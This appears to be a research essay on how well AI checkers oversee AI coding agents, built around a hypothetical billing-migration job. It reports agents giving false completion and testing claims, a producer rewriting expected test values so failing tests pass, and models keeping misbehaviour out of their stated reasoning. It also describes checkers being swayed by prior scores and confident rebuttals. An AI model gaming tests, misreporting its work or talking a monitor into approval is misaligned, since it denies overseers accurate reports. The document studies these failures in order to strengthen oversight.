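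Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. They used an automatic score based on rough signs, such as whether the change touched the types of file that the description mentioned. The score missed 45% of the mismatches in a sample that people had labelled. Yang and colleagues instead checked individual claims against the records, and a description can fit its code well but still contain a false claim about testing. Most descriptions are probably roughly right, but a checker can't safely rely on every claim in them.

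Admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

Notes from the middle of a task may be less reliable than final reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that agents reported their progress less accurately at intermediate checkpoints than at completion. The gap was statistically significant in six of seven systems and ranged from 29 to 89 percentage points. A checker at stage 8 of the billing job relies on such notes. Suppose the producer planned to compare the tax calculation with real invoices, ran only its own sample tests, and wrote "Tax calculation verified against invoices". The checker would have a reason to skip the comparison that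 could reveal the error.

### Fingerprint examiners and irrelevant case details

Human experts are open to the same influence. A fingerprint examiner decides whether two prints match, and a suspect's confession has no bearing on the patterns in the prints. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study by Dror and colleagues in which examiners rejudged prints after being led to believe that the suspect either had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments.

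The context may not explain all of those changes. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes that examiners sometimes reverse their decisions even without biasing information. But researchers have found similar effects of context in other forensic fields, including toxicology and DNA mixture analysis.

Some crime laboratories now withhold details that an examiner doesn't need. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports the persistent objection that context makes decisions more accurate. It also describes a reply by Bill Thompson, whose *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models the examiner's task with signal detection theory. In his analysis, irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

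This could happen through double counting, for example. A court may hear about a confession, then hear from an examiner whom the confession influenced, and treat the two as separate evidence. A user may do the same with the producer's confident summary and the approval of a checker that read that summary.

### The case for reading the reasoning

The comparison with forensics is limited because a confession contains no information about the prints, whereas the producer's reasoning may contain facts about the work that aren't visible in the artifact. Suppose some tests fail at stage 4 of the billing job, and the producer replaces the expected totals with whatever the code printed. The finished tests pass and look ordinary. If the producer wrote "I'll change the expected values so the tests pass", a checker that reads the reasoning can catch the change, which a checker with only the artifact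 would probably miss. Reasoning can also expose a poor method, such as estimating a figure for the whole database from its first hundred rows.

However, the producer's reasoning is an incomplete record of what it did. *Gaming the Judge* cites earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and that models may learn to keep misbehaviour out of it. An admission that the producer altered a test is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A log of commands and their results partly avoids this problem, because the harness records the edit to the test whatever the producer writes about it. In *AgentSWE*, such records showed that four reports contained assurances about code that never ran in its final form.

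More disclosure may also reduce false alarms, because a checker that doesn't know what the work is for may object to deliberate choices. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this by varying only what AI checkers saw. Of the four kinds of input they compared, stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. In another test, a model revised its answers using a checker's reports. When the checker had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any report raised it to 87%.

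So a checker that lacks the requirements can be worse than no checker. But Kumar and colleagues withheld the user's instructions and the source material, not the producer's reasoning. In the billing job, the company can tell the checker directly that bills must stay the same. Giving a checker the requirements doesn't prevent every false alarm, though. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI checkers often rejected correct code even with a precise description of the task.

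Sometimes only the producer has the information that explains a choice. For example, it may have rounded the tax on each line of an invoice because it found a local rule that requires this. A checker without that information could reasonably flag the rounding as a bug. The producer can prevent this false alarm by naming the rule and its source. The checker can then read the rule directly, without first reading an argument that the code is right.

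### Which questions need the producer's reasoning

The correctness of finished code seldom depends on how the producer arrived at it. To judge stage 2, the checker needs the request, the code and evidence about the unit from the old system. To judge whether a report is true, it needs the log of what the producer ran and the results. In either case, the producer's reasoning may point to something worth checking, but it can't show whether the code is correct or the report is true.

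But if the checker has to find out whether the producer knowingly altered a test or ignored an instruction, the producer's reasoning may be the only direct evidence of its intent. The checker also needs the reasoning when the method is part of what the user asked for, as in a proof or a forecast, because the derivation is then part of the artifact.

Many jobs require checking both the artifact and the producer's conduct. A single checker that reads everything at the start may approve the artifact because of an explanation it read only to look for misconduct. A harness can assign the two checks to separate checkers, or withhold the producer's reasoning until the checker has recorded its own verdict on the artifact.

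## Earlier verdicts and repeated exchanges

Recording a verdict before reading the producer's reasoning protects only that verdict. By the next round, the old verdict is usually in the project notes or the conversation, and the producer may have replied to it. The checker can then rely too heavily on the old verdict, or give it up too easily when the producer objects. In the billing job, the checker makes both mistakes. It drops a good question at stage 2 after a confident reply, then treats the answer as settled for the next six stages.

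### Scoring work with an old score attached

Anchoring is the tendency of later judgments to move toward an earlier number or verdict. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it by having people watch a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimate what share of African countries belonged to the UN. The estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

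Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an old score has a similar pull on AI checkers. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts came from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, five from each, and the experimenters had aimed for work that was competent but not exceptional. Each model scored each text under three conditions:

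- With no history, the prompt held only the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- With a revision notice, the prompt added that the text was a revision.
- With a prior score, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The experimenters drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality, but the prompt presented it as genuine. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four settings for the randomness of the model's output. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the condition with an earlier score to the one with no history.

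| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown a prior score, although two of them shifted only slightly. The change for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance, as could the changes in pass rate in the last two rows.

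All the prior scores were failing because the experiment copied a workflow in which accepted work doesn't come back for review. The result therefore shows that a checker's verdict depends on the earlier one, but not that repeated review makes checkers lenient. Seven earlier approvals, as in the billing job, may raise a checker's verdict in the same way, but Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test passing scores.

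The effect was weakest in code review, where scores fell by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. This is mildly reassuring for coding agents, but the result comes from five texts, and the effect varied more in code review than elsewhere.

Both the presence of a failing prior score and its size can affect a new score. On one piece of creative writing, the chance that GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100% when the prompt included a failing prior score, and it made practically no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, GPT-4.1's new score was about 0.27 points higher for each extra point in the prior score. The prompt with the prior score also contained an attempt number, which may explain part of the shift.

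Kapetanovic and colleagues note that prior scores can help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. That is a good reason to combine a genuine earlier score with a second checker's score after both checkers have finished. But if the second checker has already moved its score towards the first, combining the two counts the first one twice.

### Wrong labels that survive a second look

The same researchers also used 441 messaging campaigns that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. A small model, Llama-3-8B, first classified the campaigns and got about half right, and GPT-4.1 then reviewed the campaigns.

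Llama had mislabelled 222 of the campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it had no history and 51 when it saw only a revision notice. When it saw the old label, it corrected 25, which is 48% fewer than with no history.

For the other 219 campaigns, which Llama had labelled correctly, the experimenters put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 campaigns it had judged correctly without any history, it switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 (10.18%).

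This result is closer to the billing job than the scores are, because the labels could mislead in any direction. The old labels for the 222 campaigns also came from a different, much weaker model, and GPT-4.1 still followed them. The note "Amounts in dollars, confirmed in review" could similarly influence a new checker that had no part in the original approval.

Suppose a first review leaves errors in 2% of stages, and a second review would catch half of them, leaving 1%. If seeing the first review's approvals prevents 48% of those catches, the second review finds only about a quarter of the remaining errors instead of half, and about 1.5% of stages still have errors.

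Instructions did not reliably prevent earlier verdicts from influencing the model. On one summary, seeing a prior score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43. The drop grew to 0.63 when the model was told to analyse each criterion step by step, and was 0.46 when it was warned to disregard the old scores. The warning worked better with the campaign labels. Average accuracy on the correctly labelled campaigns no longer fell, and only 4.3% of GPT-4.1's correct judgments changed to the supplied wrong label, compared with 13.4% with step-by-step analysis. But on the campaigns that Llama had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected only 22.5% when it saw the old label with the warning, compared with 29.7% when it didn't see the label. Leaving out the old score avoids the problem more directly.

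### Conclusions that spread from one item to the next

A checker can also anchor on its own conclusion even when no one has recorded it as a verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They then had AI checkers rate criticisms too, covering several about the same paper in one conversation.

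One of the papers was about a silicon LED, but its human reviews appeared to include comments on a different paper, about biosensors. The AI checker concluded that the reviewer had read the wrong paper. It then dismissed one comment after another in nearly the same words. Some later comments were about the LED, such as how it sheds heat and how much current it can take, and the scientists had rated those comments correct.

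In a milder case, reviewers made three similar comments about a lack of replication. The AI checker rated all of them significant, with almost identical reasoning, but the scientists considered them marginal. Kim and colleagues found these cases by reading the checker's errors. They didn't compare shared conversations with separate ones, so how often this happens is unknown.

This kind of carry-over is easy to miss in an average. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. An average counts ten linked mistakes the same as ten scattered ones, but linked mistakes can leave one part of a task with no working review, which scattered mistakes do not.

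In the billing job, the checker decides at stage 8 that new customers explain the high totals. It then sees unusually high tax at stage 9 and unusually large refunds at stage 10, and the same explanation fits both. The explanation seems better established with each use, even though nobody has counted the customers.

A shared conversation saves work because the checker doesn't have to reread the paper for each criticism. But Kim and colleagues suggest judging each item separately or adding an explicit reset between items.

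### Verdicts under challenge

Checkers often abandon an earlier verdict when someone disputes it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two answers to each of 100 prompts. Repeating the request changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the models to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the answer that the model had rejected reversed 49% of the verdicts, and 74% when the message claimed that outside experts disagreed.

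In a second version, each message favoured a randomly chosen answer, so about half of the messages supported the model's verdict. The models changed 19.4% of their verdicts. That is somewhat fewer than expected from the first result, so 49% is probably towards the top of the range. Verdicts were no more likely to move towards the favoured answer than away from it. The models may have been reacting more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge.

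A team that tested its checker by running it twice would have judged these models very stable. The models' stated confidence would not have revealed the problem either, since it was at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict. When the models changed a verdict, their new explanation shared little wording with the old one, which suggests that they were producing reasons for the new verdict rather than correcting a specific mistake in the old one.

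In the first version, the models reversed 54% of the verdicts that had disagreed with human preferences, but also 45% of those that had agreed. About two thirds of the original verdicts had agreed, so 64% of the reversals made the verdict worse. Reversals at the same rates would do more harm to a more accurate checker. If 90% of its original verdicts were right, 88% of its reversals would make the verdict worse.

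These were older models choosing between short answers. *When AI reviews science* (2026) tested a setting closer to a producer defending its work. An AI referee criticised scientific papers and then received a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. The referee raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered it for none. Exchanges like this already take place outside experiments. The reviewing service that Kim and colleagues built lets authors challenge a criticism, which the AI then defends or concedes.

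A verdict can change and then change back as an exchange continues. Dutta and Moharir challenged 59 verdicts three times each. After the first challenge, which only expressed doubt, 10.2% of the verdicts differed from the original. That figure rose to 39.0% after an appeal to experts, then fell to 18.6% after a message with arguments. The recorded verdict can therefore depend on when the harness ends the exchange, and always giving the producer the last word favours the producer.

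Checkers tend to keep their earlier verdicts unless the producer challenges them, and then they tend to give way. The two tendencies are worse together than either is alone. A confident reply can make a checker drop an objection in a single round, and the approval then stays in the context and biases later verdicts toward approval, so the producer at stage 2 of the billing job has to persuade the checker only once.

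### False consensus between checkers

A second checker could watch for this, but it can give in too. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses the term "false consensus" for agreement that agents reach without enough evidence. To a user, this agreement looks like two independent approvals.

They found the problem in their own system. The producer writes an artifact, and the harness freezes it while two other agents, a checker and a critic, discuss it. The checker writes a review, and the critic asks whether each reported bug is real and whether the checker missed any. They reply to each other until they agree or reach five rounds. The producer can edit the artifact only after the discussion ends, and the harness then starts a new review of the edited version. If the checker and critic agree immediately that the work has no flaws, the harness accepts it.

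Qiu and Gill ran every agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared several arrangements on three benchmarks. They used 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. SWE-PRBench compares the system's comments on 100 real code changes with those of the human reviewers. Its F1 score combines the share of the system's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the system found. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues to fix.

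| Arrangement | LiveCodeBench, solved | SWE-PRBench, F1 | SWE-bench Verified, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer alone | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Producer criticises its own work | 77% | – | – |
| One checker | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate checkers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| Three checkers, with a fourth to combine their reviews (MARS) | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Checker and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
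| Checker and critic, with an evidence rule | – | 0.533 | – |

On the programming problems, one checker made no difference, while a checker with a critic raised the success rate by ten percentage points. This probably overstates what the critic adds, because the producer could edit its code only once with one checker but could go through several rounds of review and editing with the critic.

With the checker and critic, the producer fixed 18 more of the real issues than it did alone, using about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). For one bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the producer working alone and the MARS system both repaired only the symptom. The new system's checker made the same mistake at first, but the critic noticed it and the discussion turned to the cause. The resulting patch was the only one to pass the hidden tests.

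The critic can also fail to reject a bad idea. In another issue, the checker suggested that users might need a function nobody had asked for, and the critic didn't object. The producer added the function, and the patch failed. The producer had solved this issue when working alone.

On SWE-PRBench, the checker and critic did worse than every other arrangement. In one of two cases Qiu and Gill examined, the critic confirmed the checker's vague suspicions and added another, and the benchmark counted three of the five final comments as fabricated. In the other, the checker approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The checker replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic agreed, and the bug was left out of the review.

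Qiu and Gill's remedy was to require the critic to agree, cite code that contradicts the checker's claim, or state a concern that it can't support with code. The checker can dismiss such a concern only by citing code that refutes it. With this rule and no change to the agents or the connections between them, the F1 score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the best result in the comparison. They measured the improvement on the same 100 changes in which they had found the failures, so it may be smaller elsewhere.

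*DIAGPaper* (2026), a system that looks for weaknesses in scientific papers, applies a similar idea to arguments between a checker and an agent that represents the author. They argue about each criticism for at most three rounds, and the author's agent can win by giving substantial evidence from the paper that the checker can't counter. The limit gives the author's agent fewer chances to make the checker concede through persistence, but a checker that concedes easily may also fail to counter weak evidence.

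A citation does not always settle the point either. At stage 2 of the billing job, the producer could cite the column name, which is in the code but is consistent with both units.

### Conformity in debate and hidden identities

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a majority vote. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used two measures of how an agent reacts when another agent disagrees. Conformity is the chance that the agent switches to the other agent's previous answer, and obstinacy is the chance that it repeats its own.

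In their model of the debate, the gap between the two has two sources:

conformity − obstinacy = [(*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)] ÷ *B*

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the strengths of the agent's prior belief in its own answer and in the other agent's answer. The agent adds the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ to these answers because of who gave them, and *B* is the total strength of its beliefs after the update. If both agents are copies of one model, neither is better informed on average, so the difference in belief should average zero. Any remaining gap must come from the weights, and so from the labels "yours" and "another agent's".

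When Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with another agent on medical questions, it switched to the other agent's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. When the experimenters removed the labels showing which agent gave each answer, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%. With the labels, models leaned towards the other agent's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which leaned towards its own answers.

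For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, hiding identities reduced the rate at which the agent switched from a right answer to a wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a right one by only 14.9%. This difference matters because hiding identities would be of little use if it made agents ignore good corrections as often as bad ones. The models were fairly small and the questions had short answers, so the benefit may be different in a dispute over a large code change.

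This deference is compatible with self-attribution bias, in which models judge their own work too favourably, because in the tests of that bias nobody else had proposed another answer. Dutta and Moharir found the same contrast with a single verdict, which models kept after neutral requests to reconsider but not after a challenge. Choi and colleagues report that in debates, the distorting effects of identity accumulate over more rounds and can increase with the number of other agents.

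A harness can use the finding by presenting a dispute as two unlabelled positions. At stage 2 of the billing job, one position would be that the code establishes the unit, and the other that it doesn't. The checker would then have to compare the reasons without knowing which position was its own. This works only if the checker can't tell from the earlier conversation, so it fits best with a second review in a fresh session.

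### Telling a justified change from a concession

A checker needs to be able to change its verdict, because producers sometimes have good answers to its objections, such as the local tax rule behind the rounding on invoices. It should do so in response to new evidence, not just because the producer insists.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) provides a way to measure this over many exchanges. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the experimenters then challenged each with a conflicting answer from another model. The original answer was right in roughly half the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest. A model that responds to evidence should switch often when the challenge is right and seldom when it is wrong, while a model that concedes will switch often in both cases.

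The table gives averages for the eight models. The last column assumes equal numbers of right and wrong challenges.

| How the model meets the other answer | Switches when the other answer is wrong | Switches when the other answer is right | Share of switches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer, as a neutral comparison | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| In a follow-up message, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 59% |
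| In a formal follow-up that gives only the answer | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| In the casual follow-up "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% | 55% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence of concession. Both messages give the model an answer with no reasons, but models switched in 84.5% of cases overall after the casual assertion and in 24.1% after the formal message. The difference must come from the wording. Some models may have taken "The answer should be C" as an instruction, which would also be a poor reason for a checker to change its verdict.

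Full reasoning made the models accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, much like the explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiment on images. Seven of the eight models switched less often in the side-by-side comparison than when the same argument came as a challenge, and a larger share of the switches was correct. GPT-4o-mini switched more often in the comparison.

These rates describe a checker in general. To judge a single change of verdict, it helps to ask how likely the producer's reply would be if the producer were wrong. Bayes' rule puts this as

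odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of this reply if the claim is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

Suppose the checker at stage 2 thinks it equally likely that the amounts are in dollars or in cents. The column name is new evidence if the checker hadn't noticed it. If 90% of such columns holding dollars and 70% of those holding cents have "usd" in the name, the chance that the amounts are in dollars rises only from 50% to 56%. The producer's confidence adds almost nothing, because a producer that sincerely believes a mistake defends it just as firmly as a correct choice. But an old invoice for $49.99 that matches the stored value 4999 should settle the matter, because the match would be very hard to explain if the amounts were in dollars.

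To test whether the checker updated on the evidence or just conceded to the producer, a harness can replay the exchange from just before the producer's reply in two versions. In one, the checker receives only the new evidence, without the producer's conclusion or any sign of who supplied the evidence. In the other, it receives only the conclusion, in the same confident tone. If the verdict changes only in the version with the evidence, the checker has probably updated on it. If the conclusion alone changes the verdict, the checker has conceded, even if the new verdict is right. Each version needs several runs, because one changed verdict could be chance. The test follows the logic of Kim and Khashabi's comparisons, but they didn't try it in this form.

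For stage 2, the evidence version would contain the column name and the claim about yearly contracts. If a checker approves the stage on those grounds alone, it has misjudged the evidence rather than conceded to the producer. It may share the producer's assumption about what "usd" means. The replay test can't detect this error because the checker misreads the evidence in the same way in both versions of the exchange.

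Replaying every exchange would take a lot of compute. Dutta and Moharir propose a rule that would take less, though they didn't test it. Under this rule, the checker must name a substantive error in its earlier verdict before changing it. At stage 2, the checker had said that nothing in the change established the unit. To withdraw that objection, it would have to point to something that does.

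## Measuring lost independence while a task runs

Replaying one exchange shows whether a checker conceded a single point. It doesn't show how many of the producer's errors the checker still catches after eight stages of shared conversation. That is its effective recall, which *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* defines as

effective recall = *q*(1 − *ρ*)

Here *q* is the checker's nominal recall, the fraction of errors it catches when their cause doesn't affect it. The dependence *ρ* is the chance that whatever led the producer into an error also affects the checker, in which case the checker misses the error. With *q* at 0.8 and *ρ* at 0.5, the formula gives 40%, as in the opening example, where 6% of stages were left wrong.

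In a long task, *ρ* may rise as the shared conversation grows. Suppose it starts at 0 in the billing job and grows by 0.1 with each stage:

| Stage | *ρ* | Effective recall | Chance that the stage stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 56% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 24% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 8% | 9.2% |

If the producer repairs every error the checker catches, all ten stages are correct 56% of the time, compared with 82% if *ρ* had stayed at 0. The values of *ρ* are invented, and nobody has measured such a rise.

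A fresh session has also not been proven to lower *ρ*. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* calls this hypothesis "plausible and not established" and contains no measured value of *ρ*. A fresh session adds no evidence, so any gain must come from how the model handles the evidence it already has. The proposed test is to run the same checker prompt on the same work, once inside the producer's conversation and once in a fresh session. The paper predicts that the fresh session will do better, and that its advantage will grow as the conversation gets longer.

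A catch rate alone can't reveal *ρ*, because a rate of 40% could come from a good checker with shared assumptions or from a poor checker with none. The comparison has to be with a fresh session of the same model:

dependence added by the conversation = 1 − (standing checker's catch rate ÷ fresh checker's catch rate)

The standing checker is the one that has stayed in the conversation since stage 1. Both checkers have the same training, so this ratio doesn't measure any blind spots that come from training.

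### Why a high approval rate is weak evidence

Most teams already have the checker's approval rate, which is much easier to get than its catch rate. An essay on the engineering blog tianpan.co describes a team whose supervising agent approved 97% of its subagents' plans on first review. The team concluded that the subagents were competent, but a later red-team review concluded that the supervisor was too similar to them to judge their plans.

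This is an anecdote, but arithmetic shows that a 97% approval rate fits either conclusion. Suppose the producer makes errors in 2.5% of stages, and the checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of sound stages. The checker then approves about 97% of stages, and 0.5% of all stages pass with an error. If the producer instead makes errors in 10% of stages and the checker catches only 20% of them, with the same rate of false alarms, the checker still approves about 97% of stages, but 8% of all stages pass with an error.

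A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. The rate may rise because the later stages are easier, because the producer has learned from earlier objections, or because the checker has stopped examining the work.

High scores have the same problem. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models review 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, and the models caught 12.1% of them. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper raised the catch rate to 22.2%.

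### Planted defects

A team can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors that it knows about. In a running task, this could work as follows:

1. The harness copies the checker's session just before the checker reviews a stage.
2. A tester puts one error into a copy of the artifact and confirms that the error makes a result wrong.
3. One copy of the checker reviews the altered artifact, and another reviews the original.
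4. The tester counts a catch only if the checker names the planted error and doesn't raise the same objection to the original.
5. The harness deletes the copies, so the error never enters the real work and the checker never learns of the test.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses the pairing in steps 3 and 4, with 60 planted one-digit slips and 60 planted conceptual defects, which misstate a rule or formula without changing any digit. Each of four AI judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors. A set of only arithmetic slips would not test for conceptual defects like the wrong unit in the billing job, where 4999 is the correct stored number and only its meaning is wrong.

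Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, planted 65 defects in the software tools of a working agent system. Automatic checks stopped 18 of them, and an AI checker stopped 46 of the other 47, naming the planted defect in 44 of its 46 rejections. But the checker also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. Most of these objections pointed to real weaknesses, usually in the tests, but a 98% catch rate is still less impressive when the checker rejects more than half of ordinary changes. Across eight models tested in the same role, the checker caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 ordinary changes.

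A single verdict can be unstable. The checker let only one defect through, and when Zhou submitted the same package in two more runs, the checker rejected it both times.

Zhou's checker keeps no memory between submissions because claims of earlier approval can sway AI reviewers. The result therefore gives a baseline for a fresh checker but doesn't measure whether a checker loses independence over a long task.

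Planted defects also have a more basic weakness. A checker that has absorbed the producer's assumptions may still catch them, because the producer has never explained or defended them. Similarly, models judge fixed examples more strictly than their own new work. One remedy is to plant mistakes people have found in the producer's earlier work. Zhou took 11 defects from objections the checker had raised in earlier analyses. These are realistic, but they favour the checker because they resemble errors it has already caught. Errors found after the work was approved would be a harder test.

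A tester could also plant the cause of an error and let the producer make the mistake itself. In a practice copy of the billing job, the tester could give a column of cents a misleading name and let the producer misread it, build on that reading and explain it to the checker. This takes much longer than editing a finished file, but it comes closer to measuring *ρ*.

### How many defects a comparison needs

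Suppose the standing checker catches 32 of 40 planted defects early in the billing job and 22 of 40 late in the job. Its catch rate has dropped from 80% to 55%. To judge whether chance could explain the drop, divide it by its standard error, using the combined catch rate of 54 out of 80, or 0.675:

*z* = (0.80 − 0.55) ÷ √(0.675 × 0.325 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 2.4

If the true catch rate hadn't changed, a gap this large in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time. The size of the drop is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 45 percentage points.

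With 10 defects at each point and the same two rates, *z* would be about 1.2, and chance would produce a gap that large nearly a quarter of the time. In a trial reported in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an audit found 10 of 12 planted defects. The 95% interval for its catch rate was 55% to 95%, too wide to distinguish a mediocre checker from an excellent one.

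The calculation also assumes that each defect is a separate trial. If the tester puts the 40 defects into eight files, a checker that misunderstands one file may miss all five defects in it. With a correlation of 0.2 between defects in the same file, *z* drops from 2.4 to about 1.8, and chance becomes a fairly plausible explanation. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports this effect in real data. Its planted defects came from only eight cases, and correcting for that raised two *p*-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large) from 0.017 and 0.019 to 0.0625 and 0.109. The detection rate also differed between runs of the same review design, with the planted defect found in 15 of 24 reviews in one run and 20 of 24 in another.

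Each defect goes to a separate copy of the checker, so a tester can fit 40 defects into one stage by spreading them over many files. But all the copies share the same earlier conversation, so the result describes only that job. The team has to repeat the test on several jobs to learn how the harness behaves in general.

### Separating the producer's influence from context length

A drop from 32 catches to 22 could have several causes. The later defects may be harder to find, or the checker may be doing worse simply because its context is longer, whatever the context contains. To separate these causes from the producer's influence, the tester can give the same 40 late defects to three checkers that run on the same model. The catches here are again invented:

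| Checker at stage 8 | Context | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The request and the artifact | 32 of 40 |
| Fresh, with padding | The request, the artifact and irrelevant text as long as the conversation | 29 of 40 |
| Standing | The request, the artifact and the whole conversation | 22 of 40 |

The fresh checker does as well as the standing checker did early in the job, so the late defects are probably no harder than the early ones. With padding, the checker catches three fewer defects, which is the effect of length. With the real conversation instead of padding, it catches seven fewer still. Relative to the padded checker, the conversation adds a dependence of 1 − 22/29, or about 0.24. If the padded checker had also caught 22, length alone would explain the drop, and withholding the producer's explanations would help only by shortening the context.

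Forty defects are barely enough for this comparison. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the difference between 29 and 22 catches gives a *z* of only 1.6. Because both checkers reviewed the same 40 defects, the tester can get more from the data by looking only at those on which they disagree. If the padded checker alone caught eight and the standing checker alone caught one, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

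*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* used similar padding in a pilot, placing up to about 63,000 tokens of number-free prose, presented as earlier session material, before arithmetic problems. The test detected no decline in the model's arithmetic, but at the greatest length the model left out the required answer line in 25.5% of its responses. A tester who automatically scores whether the checker catches defects could mistake a formatting failure like this for a missed defect.

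Padding with irrelevant prose probably understates the effect of length, because a checker can ignore it but has to sort through text about the job. A transcript of similar length from another billing project would be a closer match.

### Parallel checks of the real work

A tester can plant only errors that someone has thought of. The harness can cover the producer's own errors by giving the real artifact to a fresh session while the standing checker reviews it. A person or a test then settles each finding that appears in only one of the two reviews.

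The standing checker's catch rate can be estimated as the share of the fresh checker's confirmed findings that the standing checker also reported. If the fresh checker finds 15 real errors and the standing checker reported 10 of them, the estimate is 67%. A fall in this share over the stages suggests that the standing checker is losing independence on the errors that matter. The estimate is too high if both checkers share a blind spot, because an error that neither reports isn't counted.

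A single parallel check gives a very noisy measurement. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran the same fresh-session review three times on 30 artifacts containing 150 planted errors. The runs caught 56, 37 and 29 errors, so a team that ran only the first review would have rated its checker nearly twice as high as if it had run only the third. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody audited the matches by hand.

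Disagreement between a standing and a fresh checker is therefore normal. The harness must run at least two fresh sessions on the same artifact to measure how much they disagree with each other. If the standing checker misses confirmed errors found by a fresh session about as often as the other fresh session does, the comparison gives no sign of lost independence. Running all three checkers at every stage would be expensive, but a team can run them at a random sample of stages.

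### Estimating the errors that every checker missed

Two checkers' findings can also give an estimate of how many errors remain. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists count animals by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The mathematician George Pólya proposed it for proofreading in 1975, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, recounts. If two proofreaders find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the estimated total is

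*N* ≈ *ab* ÷ *c*

Suppose one checker finds 20 errors in the billing code and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second checker found 10 of the first checker's 20, so its catch rate seems to be about 50%. If its 15 findings are half of all the errors, there are about 30. Together the two checkers found 25, which leaves about five that both missed.

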